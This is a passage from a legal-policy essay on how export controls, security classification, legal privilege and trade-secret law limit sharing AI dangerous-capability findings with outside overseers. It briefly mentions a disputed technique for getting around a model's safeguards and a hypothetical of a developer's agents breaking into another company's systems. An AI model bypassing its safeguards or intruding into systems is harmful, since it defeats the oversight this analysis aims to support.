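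This can also affect outside evaluators who want to share their work with foreign colleagues. Many accept a redaction right, which lets the developer remove specified information from their report before publication. The research exclusion still applies if the report is only reviewed briefly to protect a patent or to catch secrets that a sponsor supplied, but it probably doesn't apply if the developer has a right to remove hazardous findings, at least for the affected material while the restriction lasts. The evaluators should then treat that material as potentially controlled, even if they hope to publish it later.

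### The control on model weights

For a time the control list had an entry for model weights. BIS added it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, through the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry, ECCN 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology), covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

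BIS argued that such models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. It chose to control the weights because they are the hardest part of a model to reproduce, while the basic design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to work out. Exporting the weights to any country would have required a licence.

Read literally, this would have stopped many AI researchers, a large share of whom are foreign nationals, from working on their own employers' models. The rule therefore exempted deemed exports to permanent, regular employees. An outside trustee or contracted evaluator is not clearly such an employee, so a foreign overseer might have needed a licence to handle weights that a foreign engineer employed by the developer could use without one.

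The AI Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that date BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear in that period which parts remained valid. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. BIS notes there that the AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule removes ECCN 4E091.

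A developer can therefore no longer cite ECCN 4E091 as the reason for withholding model weights from a foreign trustee. It may have excellent security reasons to withhold them, but those are a matter of prudence. Few overseers need a copy of the weights anyway.

### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government can also restrict a particular model without putting it on the list. BIS can notify a company in an "is informed" letter that it now needs a licence for a specified export. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule normally involves.

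On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

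The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

They also had reason to disagree about whether, under the law, a person who sends a question to a model on the developer's own machines receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. The user sees an answer but never the weights, the design or the source code, and BIS has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best counterargument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of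 questions and uses the answers to train a copy. In response, the essay compares the model's answers to object code, from which a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code. BIS still does not treat showing object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein is more open to the government's view. Some of a model's answers might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as a tool for breaking into computers. But this would support controlling only those answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which weakens the government's case because the bill would hardly have been necessary if existing law already covered such access.

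Two weeks after the letter, Commerce eased the order by dropping the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A foreign trustee who worked for neither Anthropic nor a listed organisation would still have been shut out, just as under the AI Diffusion Rule. In both cases, officials considered the people who build and use models but apparently overlooked those who check them.

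Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). No order against a named model appears to have replaced them. The episode still matters to anyone who relies on foreign evaluators, because Commerce could send another letter at any time. If that happened, a developer with an up-to-date record of its overseers' citizenship and residence could at least keep the Americans and green-card holders working while it sought a licence for the rest. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their users' nationality.

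### The controls that remain

Several older controls still apply to the contents of a dangerous-capability finding. None of them mentions AI models, but they can cover a model's output just as they can cover a human expert's notes.

- Intrusion software: this is software that evades or defeats a computer's protections in order to take data or run an intruder's instructions. BIS controls the tools for creating and delivering it, and the technology for developing it. A transcript in which a model works out a new way into a server could contain such technology.
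- Pathogens and toxins: BIS lists dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins and controls the technology for producing them. A licence is necessary for every country, including Canada.
- Weapons-related uses: an exporter needs a licence even for unlisted technology if it knows that the recipient will use it to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A separate rule restricts "US persons" from supporting such work anywhere in the world. For this purpose the term includes anyone who is in the United States, so a visiting Canadian is a US person under this rule and a foreign person under the deemed-export rule.
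- Arms: the State Department controls technical data about items on the US Munitions List, which includes some biological agents modified for use as weapons.
- Nuclear technology: the Energy Department controls technology for producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Much information about nuclear weapons is also classified, and then a reader needs a security clearance whatever the export rules allow.

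The export controls on intrusion-software technology do not apply to vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. A developer can therefore tell a foreign software maker about a flaw in its program. The exemption may not cover telling a trustee about the same flaw, because the trustee would use the information to judge whether a model is safe to release, not to help fix the flaw.

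License Exception ACE may cover findings shared with overseers who are foreign nationals. It allows many exports of cybersecurity technology without an individual licence, but excludes some countries and many foreign government bodies. It does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the recipient will use the technology to break into systems without permission.

The rules on weapons-related uses are much less of an obstacle to overseers than they sound, because they depend on what the exporter knows about the recipient's plans. A director who reads a virology transcript to prepare for a vote is not using it to build a weapon. The rules would matter if the company had evidence that an overseer was passing material to someone building one.

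The State Department's rules on nationality are stricter than the Commerce Department's. As Boston College explains, releasing arms data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A scientist who was born in China and is now only a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian under the Commerce rules, but under the arms rules a release to her is also an export to China. The State Department would almost certainly refuse to license that export.

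### Four people who want to read a cyber report

Suppose a developer in California has written a report on its new model's cyber abilities. The main part gives scores and methods without harmful detail. An appendix explains how the model built a new program for breaking into hospital servers, in enough detail to count as technology for developing intrusion software. Any of the four people below could read the main part without a licence. The table shows how export controls would probably apply to the appendix, and to a similar appendix on producing a listed virus.

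| Reader | Counts as an export to | Cyber appendix | Virus appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian trustee in California | Canada | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| The same trustee in Toronto | Canada | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Green-card holder in California | Nowhere | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| Chinese national on a work visa in California | China | Probably allowed under License Exception ACE | Licence needed |

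The Canadian trustee in California receives a deemed export when she reads the appendix on a screen, even if she takes no notes. BIS controls the cyber technology for national security reasons, but that control does not apply to exports to Canada. If she had since become a permanent resident of, say, Singapore, the release would count as an export to Singapore, and the company would have to rely on License Exception ACE.

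If the trustee reads the report at home in Toronto, the company has made an ordinary export by sending it there. The destination is Canada whatever her nationality, so sending the file to an American trustee in Toronto would also be an export to Canada. Whether the appendix needs a licence doesn't change, but the company could overlook three practical differences. It can no longer ignore object code, because that exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. If the trustee shows the appendix to a Chinese colleague in her office, BIS treats this as a deemed reexport to China, with some exceptions. Canada also has its own export controls, which apply if she sends the material on to a third country.

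Green-card holders are the easiest case because the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States, even if they were born in China and still have a Chinese passport. The arms and nuclear rules treat them the same way. But a person who has only applied for a green card still counts as a foreign national under these rules. Emailing the appendix to a green-card holder who is travelling abroad is also an export to whichever country they open it in.

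The Chinese national on a work visa is the hardest case. License Exception ACE appears to permit the company to show her the cyber appendix in the United States if she does not act for a government, but working for a state university or laboratory might count as acting for one. A cautious company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The company needs a licence to show her the virus appendix, and it may not arrive before the vote on the model's release. In the meantime, the company could give her the main report and ask a specialist who may lawfully read the appendix to answer her questions about it, as long as the answers do not reveal the controlled method.

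The export rules don't justify withholding the whole report in any of the four cases. A company that refuses to give a foreign overseer even the scores may simply not have separated them from the appendix. The rules are also a poor guide to who will leak. They may delay a scrupulous expert on a work visa for months but don't restrict a careless green-card holder, so a company still has to vet both.

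### China's Announcement No. 48

Chinese developers may soon face similar questions when they deal with foreign evaluators. On 16 October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. They also ordered exporters to start registering transfers of those technologies at once.

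The draft list has 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Five are in biomedicine, including some that concern disease-causing microorganisms, and the other 12 are in solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

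The ministries exclude AI technology that is already in the public domain, for instance through open-source release or an academic paper. This exclusion matters a great deal in China, where many leading developers publish their models' weights. It would not cover an unpublished model, and probably not an unpublished record of how testers drew out a published model's abilities.

The duty to register has been in force since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers exports that had begun by then but were not complete. A company must register before it does any of the following with a technology on the draft list:

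- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for instance by selling a patent;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, or lets the technology do so;
- makes another kind of export for which the ministry has specifically required registration.

The company has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal. China's Ministry of Commerce does not mention having to wait for approval, but officials would learn who was receiving the technology before the transfer.

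The first three situations all concern transfers to places or owners outside China, so none of them covers a foreign evaluator who reads a test report in Shanghai. The announcement also contains no equivalent of the American deemed-export rule. The draft seems to allow remote testing of a model as well. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft keeps some digital services outside the controls on large models, which is close to the distinction that Commerce ignored in its letter to Anthropic.

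If an unpublished model's technology is on the draft list, a developer would probably have to register before licensing the model to a British evaluator to run on the evaluator's own computers in London. Once the ministries adopt the catalogue, the developer would need a licence to send a restricted technology and could not send a prohibited one, however secure the evaluator's computers were.

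## Classified evaluations and overseers without clearances

Export rules depend mainly on a reader's nationality, but once the government classifies a finding, even an American director may not read it without a security clearance. Developers now let the government test their models against classified knowledge about weapons. A board may therefore have to vote on a release when most directors are not allowed to read the report containing the most alarming evidence.

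### How a company's finding becomes classified

A company can't classify its own results, however dangerous they are. Only officials with written authority can make the original decision to classify information. Under the executive order that governs most classification, they can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it.

The rules for contractors are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. If a company develops a finding outside any classified contract, officials can classify it only if it incorporates classified information that the company had already received. They generally can't classify the work of a developer's own biologists who test a model with published papers. There are two common ways in which government involvement changes this:

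- Government testers run the evaluation. The results then belong to the government, and an authorised official can classify them.
- Company staff use classified material. Suppose an agency gives cleared employees a secret list of the steps that weapons programmes find hardest, and they score a model against it. If their report restates anything on the list, they have to mark that part as classified too.

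Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons and the production of the material inside them. This information, called Restricted Data, is covered no matter who produces it, so lawyers describe it as "born secret".

Zhang and Henderson apply this doctrine to AI models in *AI “Born Secret”?*. Their main precedent is a 1979 case in which a court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer had pieced it together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in combining scattered facts, which language models do well. But the order was only preliminary, and the government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar material.

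Classification under the Energy Department's regulations is less automatic than "born secret" suggests. Under the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is presumptively classified until an official has assessed it. If a company produced it privately, however, only the Energy Secretary or the deputy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give details. Officials may not classify information to hide an error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

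If a model produces a plausible bomb design, its developer should therefore lock up the transcript and consult the department before showing it to a director, even though nobody has formally classified it yet.

It is less clear whether a model could be Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the outputs would count if the developer keeps the weights private and can filter what the model reveals. Openly released weights might count if people could extract nuclear secrets from them. If a court applied the doctrine to private weights, engineers without clearances could not lawfully work on the model they had built. Zhang and Henderson call for clear federal thresholds, which would help avoid this.

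### Government testing since May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By then, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in 2024, which continue under updated terms (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

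The new agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies may take part. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the companies' models will undergo such testing, but NIST says only that the agreements allow it. NIST does not say how many of the 40 evaluations were classified.

Classified testing had begun two years earlier. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, started checking whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Unlike most private evaluators, the NNSA's specialists know which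 answers about a warhead are correct, and that knowledge is itself classified.

Since May, CAISI has become less stable and less open. Its director resigned after a few months, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its evaluation reports, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

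Two former officials said anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

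If management tells directors without clearances that a model did well in a government test, they have no public report to compare with that account. They also can't consult the White House's voluntary AI security framework unless someone gives them a copy. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right were still urging the administration to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

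### Who needs a clearance

A developer normally needs a facility clearance before its staff can receive classified results. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an agency or an already cleared company must sponsor the developer, and the developer must need the information to meet a legitimate government requirement. The government could still test an uncleared developer's model in a government laboratory, but the developer would get only an unclassified account of the results.

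Three officials at a cleared company must always hold clearances: the senior manager with ultimate authority over the facility, the security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme. The company must also list everyone else who can influence its management or its classified work, which would normally include the directors. According to the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the government either requires each of these people to hold a clearance or allows the board to exclude them formally.

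The board excludes a director by passing a resolution and sending the government a copy. The resolution affirms that the director will neither need nor receive classified information, that the company can effectively keep it from them, and that the director is not in a position to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. This is reasonable at a company that makes radar parts, where most directors have no reason to study the classified ones. At an AI developer, however, the excluded director might chair the safety committee. The board would then be certifying that the director doesn't need information that could decide a vote on a release.

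A narrower resolution can exclude someone only from higher levels, so that a director with a Secret clearance can still read Secret reports but not Top Secret ones. A temporary resolution covers a director waiting for a clearance decision. Excluded directors always keep their votes and may still read everything unclassified.

The government could also require each of Anthropic's trustees to obtain a clearance or accept exclusion from classified information, because the trustees elect a majority of the board and so arguably have indirect influence over management.

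An overseer with a clearance must also sign a non-disclosure agreement with the government and have a need-to-know before reading classified results. The contractor rules define need-to-know as needing the information for work essential to a classified contract or programme. Deciding whether a model is safe to sell isn't obviously work of that kind, so a trustee who already holds a clearance through another job might be unable to read the results. A developer can prevent this by asking for its agreement with the government to list oversight by the board and trustees as part of the work.

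Other outside overseers have more trouble getting a clearance at all:

- Unpaid advisers: a company may request clearances only for its employees and paid consultants, and only for as many as its contracts require.
- Contracted evaluators: an evaluation firm normally needs its own facility clearance, although a cleared developer can sponsor it.
- Foreign nationals: the government can give a non-citizen limited access in rare cases, if the person has unusual skills that it urgently needs. This never extends to Top Secret information or Restricted Data. A green-card holder, whom the export rules treat like an American, counts as a foreigner here.

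A company with foreign owners has to satisfy the government that they can't reach classified information or disrupt classified work. The usual measure depends on how much power the owner has:

| Foreign owner's position | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Too few votes to elect a director | The board certifies that the owner will have no access to classified information |
| Entitled to a board seat but not in control | At least one outside director must be a cleared US citizen |
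| In control, but willing to accept a minority of board seats | A special agreement limits the owner's role; access to Top Secret information or Restricted Data may need a separate government decision |
| In control, but willing to give up its votes | Cleared US citizens whom the government approves join the board and vote the owner's shares |

Every arrangement except the first also requires a permanent board committee of cleared directors. The committee exists to protect secrets, not to judge whether products are safe, but it shows that some board members can lawfully handle material that the rest may not see.

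### A failed test and an uncleared board

Suppose a developer has seven directors. The chief executive and one independent director hold the necessary clearances, but the other five directors and all the trustees have none. Two weeks before a vote on a new model, government testers tell the company's cleared staff that the model failed a nuclear-weapons evaluation. With its safeguards off, it gave accurate help with part of a weapon design. The testers' report is classified as Secret Restricted Data.

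The staff can't make the report safe to share just by leaving out the technical details, because a paraphrase of classified information can also be classified. They have to follow the government's classification guidance. If the guidance leaves any doubt, the responsible agency decides, whatever rights the directors have under Delaware law. The table shows how some statements to the uncleared directors would probably be treated.

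| Statement | Could the staff make it? |
|---|---|
| Officials tested the model for nuclear risks. | Usually, unless the test itself is secret |
| The model failed. | Only if the guidance or the agency permits it |
| Officials advise against release until the company improves its filter. | Only with permission, but the agency has a good reason to give it |
| The model was right about a particular component. | No, because this confirms which answer is correct |
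| The model did well in the company's own tests of general chemistry. | Yes, if those tests used nothing classified |

The rule against confirming an answer applies even to material that is already public. If people with access to Restricted Data think something in a newspaper or on a website is restricted, they may not comment on its accuracy.

A developer would have more options after a failed biology test than after a failed nuclear test. It could write its own biology questions from published science, run the test again and show the results to any director it trusted with them. If it did the same with a nuclear test, the new transcripts might be Restricted Data.

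If the agency won't let the staff say even that the model failed, the company can challenge the classification, but the process is slow. Under the general contractor rules, the company must wait 60 days for an answer before it can ask the agency that supervises its security for help, and 120 days before it can appeal to an interagency panel. Challenges to Restricted Data go through the Energy Department. Neither procedure is likely to finish before a vote two weeks away, so the company should agree with the agency, before the test, on what the staff can tell the board. It can also ask that the classified details go in a separate addendum, as the rules recommend when such details make up a small part of a document.

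If the agency lets the staff tell the board that the model failed, the five uncleared directors can reasonably postpone the release on that alone. Delaware law generally protects them if they rely on the report in good faith. If the testers were wrong, the company loses some time and money, and another test can correct the mistake.

The board should be much more careful if the chief executive reports that the model passed. The directors would be hearing good news from someone who may want to release the model, about evidence they can't read. They can ask the agency to confirm the result in writing and put questions to the testers that probably have unclassified answers:

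- Did they test the version that the company plans to release?
- Did they switch off its safeguards?
- How long did they have?
- Did any of them disagree with the conclusion?

As with any closed briefing, the minutes should record what the directors did not see.

Uncleared directors can also judge whether a fix works. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing nuclear weapons, and Anthropic used it to build a filter. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the filter caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries in tests and raised no false alarms. A director needs no clearance to ask about the 5.2 percent it missed, or whether real attackers would word their questions like the test queries.

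### Summaries, cleared directors and delegates

An unclassified summary is the simplest remedy and the only one that reaches every overseer, including foreign trustees. It works well for warning overseers but less well for reassuring them, because the agency controls the text and they can't tell what it left out.

If a few directors have clearances, they can read the classified report on the board's behalf. Two cleared directors are much better than one, because they can discuss the report with each other. Senator Rockefeller had a clearance but could not consult his staff about the surveillance programme. A clearance doesn't provide expertise, so a cleared banker may understand little of a report on weapon design. The government can also take months to decide whether to grant a clearance, and the temporary Secret clearance it sometimes grants in the meantime does not cover Restricted Data.

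The board could instead choose a specialist, such as a retired weapons scientist, as its delegate. If the company hires the delegate as a paid consultant, it can request a clearance. The delegate can then question the testers and judge whether the test was fair, but has to follow the same classification guidance when reporting to the uncleared directors. To avoid a dispute after the test, the company could ask the agency to approve several possible conclusions beforehand:

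- "I agree with management's decision."
- "I disagree with it."
- "I did not see enough to judge."

The last gives away almost nothing about a weapon, but it tells the board not to rely on the test.

For a serious nuclear or biological finding, the best arrangement is probably a delegate who understands the subject, two cleared directors who can question the delegate in private, and an approved summary for everyone else. A developer that expects only occasional classified tests could manage with a delegate and a summary.

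### Whether clearances give the government a veto

The main objection to these remedies is that they let the government choose a company's overseers. Officials decide who gets a clearance and can later take it away, and nobody can appeal the withdrawal of a temporary one. A concern is that officials will do this for political reasons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke any clearance held by Christopher Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended the clearances of people at the company where Krebs worked.

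A delegate who criticised the administration's AI policy might fear similar treatment. The reports about CAISSI add to this concern because officials close to the White House could influence how the government tests a model, what it classifies and who may read the results.

Most outside overseers who are refused a clearance lose access to classified material but keep their board seat, their vote and all the unclassified evidence. The people who vote a controlling foreign owner's shares are an exception, because the government must approve them before they can serve.

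The reply is also less convincing when the decisive evidence is classified, because a director who can't see it has little basis for deciding how to vote. Developers can make this less common by running unclassified tests wherever the law allows, so that less of the evidence is classified. They can also nominate several delegates, so that if one is refused, the board may still have someone who can read the evidence.

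A board could go further and refuse to release a model if the government rejects every delegate the board proposes. This would let officials delay a release by withholding clearances, but they already have more direct ways to do that, such as the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

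## Legal privilege, trade secrets and the fear of discovery

Most dangerous-capability findings are unclassified, and no export rule stops a developer from showing them to an American trustee. The developer's lawyers may still advise against it, because they fear that the developer will lose legal privilege or a trade secret if an outsider reads the finding, or that a written finding will help someone who later sues. None of these risks makes sharing a finding illegal, and all three are risks to the developer, not the public.

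### What privilege covers

Privilege keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court proceedings. Under the usual test, the communication must be between a client and a lawyer, the client must have meant to keep it confidential and done so, and its purpose must be legal advice. Stein (2026), a federal judge in New York, applied this test to OpenAI in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

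Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 virology tasks with its safeguards off. The head of testing emails the score to the company's chief lawyer and asks whether the law requires a report to a regulator. The lawyer replies with a memo. The email and the memo are normally privileged, so someone who sues the developer can't read them. But privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer and not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The person suing can still demand the test records and ask the head of testing what the model scored.

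Telling a trustee the score therefore does not waive privilege. A similar question arose in the copyright case, where OpenAI had told the authors suing it that it deleted two datasets of pirated books "due to non-use". In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion, which she thought "likely probative of willfulness", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). One of her reasons was that OpenAI had waived privilege by giving an explanation. Stein set the order aside in February 2026 because the explanation had revealed no legal advice.

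Routine messages are not privileged just because they concern a legal risk. In October 2025 the same magistrate judge had rejected OpenAI's privilege claims over most of a set of Slack messages and emails, finding that they were not legal advice (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion*, 2025).

A company can also lose privilege through its choice of defence. If a developer argues in court that it believed in good faith a release was lawful, it may have to disclose its lawyers' advice. OpenAI avoided this by denying that it had infringed wilfully and promising not to argue good faith.

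### When an outsider reads legal advice

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that showing privileged advice to any third party can waive the privilege. Trustees, observers, advisers and evaluators usually count as third parties, even if they promise confidentiality, but directors don't, because they share the company's privilege. If the developer gives an evaluator the lawyer's memo about the virology score, a plaintiff may be able to get it too.

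One exception comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's finances, much as a translator would. The exception might cover a virologist who explains a transcript to the developer's lawyer so that the lawyer can advise on whether the company has broken the law. But there is no privilege if the client wants the expert's advice rather than the lawyer's, and a board wants the evaluator's own advice. An expert who works for the company's lawyers also can't easily report to anyone else.

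A second exception lets parties with a common legal interest, such as two developers facing the same lawsuit, share privileged material. Schwarcz and colleagues found no case that settled whether this exception covers an insurer that pays for a client's response to a cyberattack. An independent evaluator has a weaker claim than an insurer, since wanting a model to be safe isn't a legal interest. New York's highest court also limits the exception to parties who face litigation or reasonably expect it.

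Companies have also argued for selective waiver, which would let them show privileged documents to a government agency and still keep them from everyone else. One federal appeals court accepted the idea in 1978, but most others that have considered it have rejected it. After the hospital chain Columbia/HCA gave the Justice Department internal audits of its billing under a strict confidentiality agreement, a federal appeals court ruled in 2002 that the company could no longer withhold them from private plaintiffs. Courts that reject selective waiver reason that privilege exists to make clients candid with their lawyers, and that a company shouldn't be able to choose which of its opponents may read a document. Since even an agreement with the Justice Department didn't preserve privilege, a developer's agreement with an evaluator probably won't either.

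Legislators can let companies share information with the government without losing legal protection for it. Schwarcz and colleagues cite a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which a company does not waive any legal privilege or protection by reporting. Another federal statute preserves privilege when banks show documents to their supervisors, whom Amodei cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators. No such statute covers documents shown to those evaluators, so a developer has good reason to withhold its lawyers' files from them. A future law on frontier AI could add that protection.

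Work product is a separate protection for documents that a party or its consultants prepare because they expect litigation. An opponent who shows enough need can sometimes overcome it. Sharing a document puts this protection at much less risk than it does privilege, because a company generally loses work-product protection only by disclosing the document to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), an appeals court held that Dow Chemical had kept the protection when it showed its auditor documents about expected tax litigation. Foley & Lardner's *Sixth Circuit Protects Internal Investigation Materials from Disclosure in Civil Suit* (2025) describes similar reasoning in a case about the energy company FirstEnergy, whose auditor was independent but not an adversary.

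An evaluator under a confidentiality agreement resembles those auditors, but one who is free to publish resembles them less, because publication could expose the material to an adversary. A tester from an agency that might sue the developer could count as an adversary.

### Technical reports that went through lawyers

A developer might try to protect its test results by having its lawyers commission the tests. Companies have often done this with investigations of data breaches, and judges have been sceptical.

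In 2019 a hacker obtained the personal data of about 106 million people who had applied for credit from Capital One. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant, and after the breach its outside law firm signed an agreement for Mandiant to do the same kind of work. The law firm received Mandiant's report first. The report then went to the board, about fifty employees, four federal regulators and an accounting firm, according to the law firm Willkie (2020). A magistrate judge ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing over the breach, and a district judge upheld the order in June 2020, as National Law Review's *District Court Decides Capital One Forensic Report Dispute* reported. The district judge reviewed only the claim of work-product protection, and Capital One lost because it would have needed much the same report without any lawsuit.

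A court denied the law firm Clark Hill both protections. Hackers broke into the firm's network in 2017 and published confidential information about a client, the Chinese businessman Guo Wengui, who sued. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, an ordinary one by its usual security contractor and a separate one by the consultants Duff & Phelps for its lawyers. Boasberg (2021), in *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC*, found no evidence that the ordinary investigation had produced findings. The Duff & Phelps report was the only full account of the attack, it contained pages of security recommendations, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that the firm had wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice.

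A company can keep an investigation for its lawyers confidential if it is genuinely separate from the one for the business. After a data breach at the retailer Target, one team investigated for the business and another for the lawyers. Target disclosed the first team's work, and in 2015 a court let it keep most of the second team's work confidential.

Capability tests are harder to protect than breach reports because they take place before anything has gone wrong. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that companies can rarely keep pre-breach security tests out of court. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits, the court treated them as a normal part of business, even though lawyers had supervised them. A developer whose own policy promises tests before every major release could hardly claim that it ran them only because it expected a lawsuit.

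Lawyers have a stronger claim to privilege after an incident. In October 2025 a federal appeals court protected the lawyer-led investigations that FirstEnergy commissioned after a bribery scandal. Anders, Jackson and Holt (2025), in *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work-Product Protections in Internal Investigations*, note that the protection held even though the results also informed business decisions. The court reasoned that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*, 2025). If a developer's agents break into another company's systems, a lawyer-led inquiry into the developer's liability might therefore stay confidential, but the logs of what the agents did would not.

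Legal privilege usually justifies withholding a lawyer's memo from an evaluator, but it hardly ever justifies withholding scores, methods or transcripts.

### Trade secrets

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it. An elicitation method would normally qualify. It is less clear that a bad test score would. A competitor might learn something from the score, but the Act doesn't protect information whose secrecy only spares the company embarrassment.

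A company can share a trade secret with outsiders and still be taking reasonable measures to protect it. Rockwell, which made printing presses, had to show drawings of its parts to someone to have them made. It lent them to outside machine shops that had signed confidentiality agreements. Some copies never came back, and a competitor acquired a number of drawings. A trial judge threw out Rockwell's lawsuit, ruling that the company had been too careless. In 1991 an appeals court revived the case, observing that "perfect security is not optimum security".

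A developer may lose its trade secret if it shares its elicitation method with an evaluator who hasn't promised to keep it confidential, but the secret normally survives if the evaluator first signs a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should not expire while the method is still valuable, because some courts have held that a secret loses protection once the duty of confidence ends.

The current trade-secret cases among AI companies don't suggest that evaluators are the main source of leaks. xAI and Apple have both sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining secrets through their former employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* and *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*. A judge dismissed xAI's suit in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. In Apple's suit,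 another judge told OpenAI in October to produce some documents faster. Since winning compensation after a leak can be hard, companies have reason to choose evaluators carefully, but that difficulty doesn't justify refusing to have any.

### When a finding becomes evidence

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents if they are relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the case. The lawyers' third fear is that a written finding will show what the company knew before someone was hurt.

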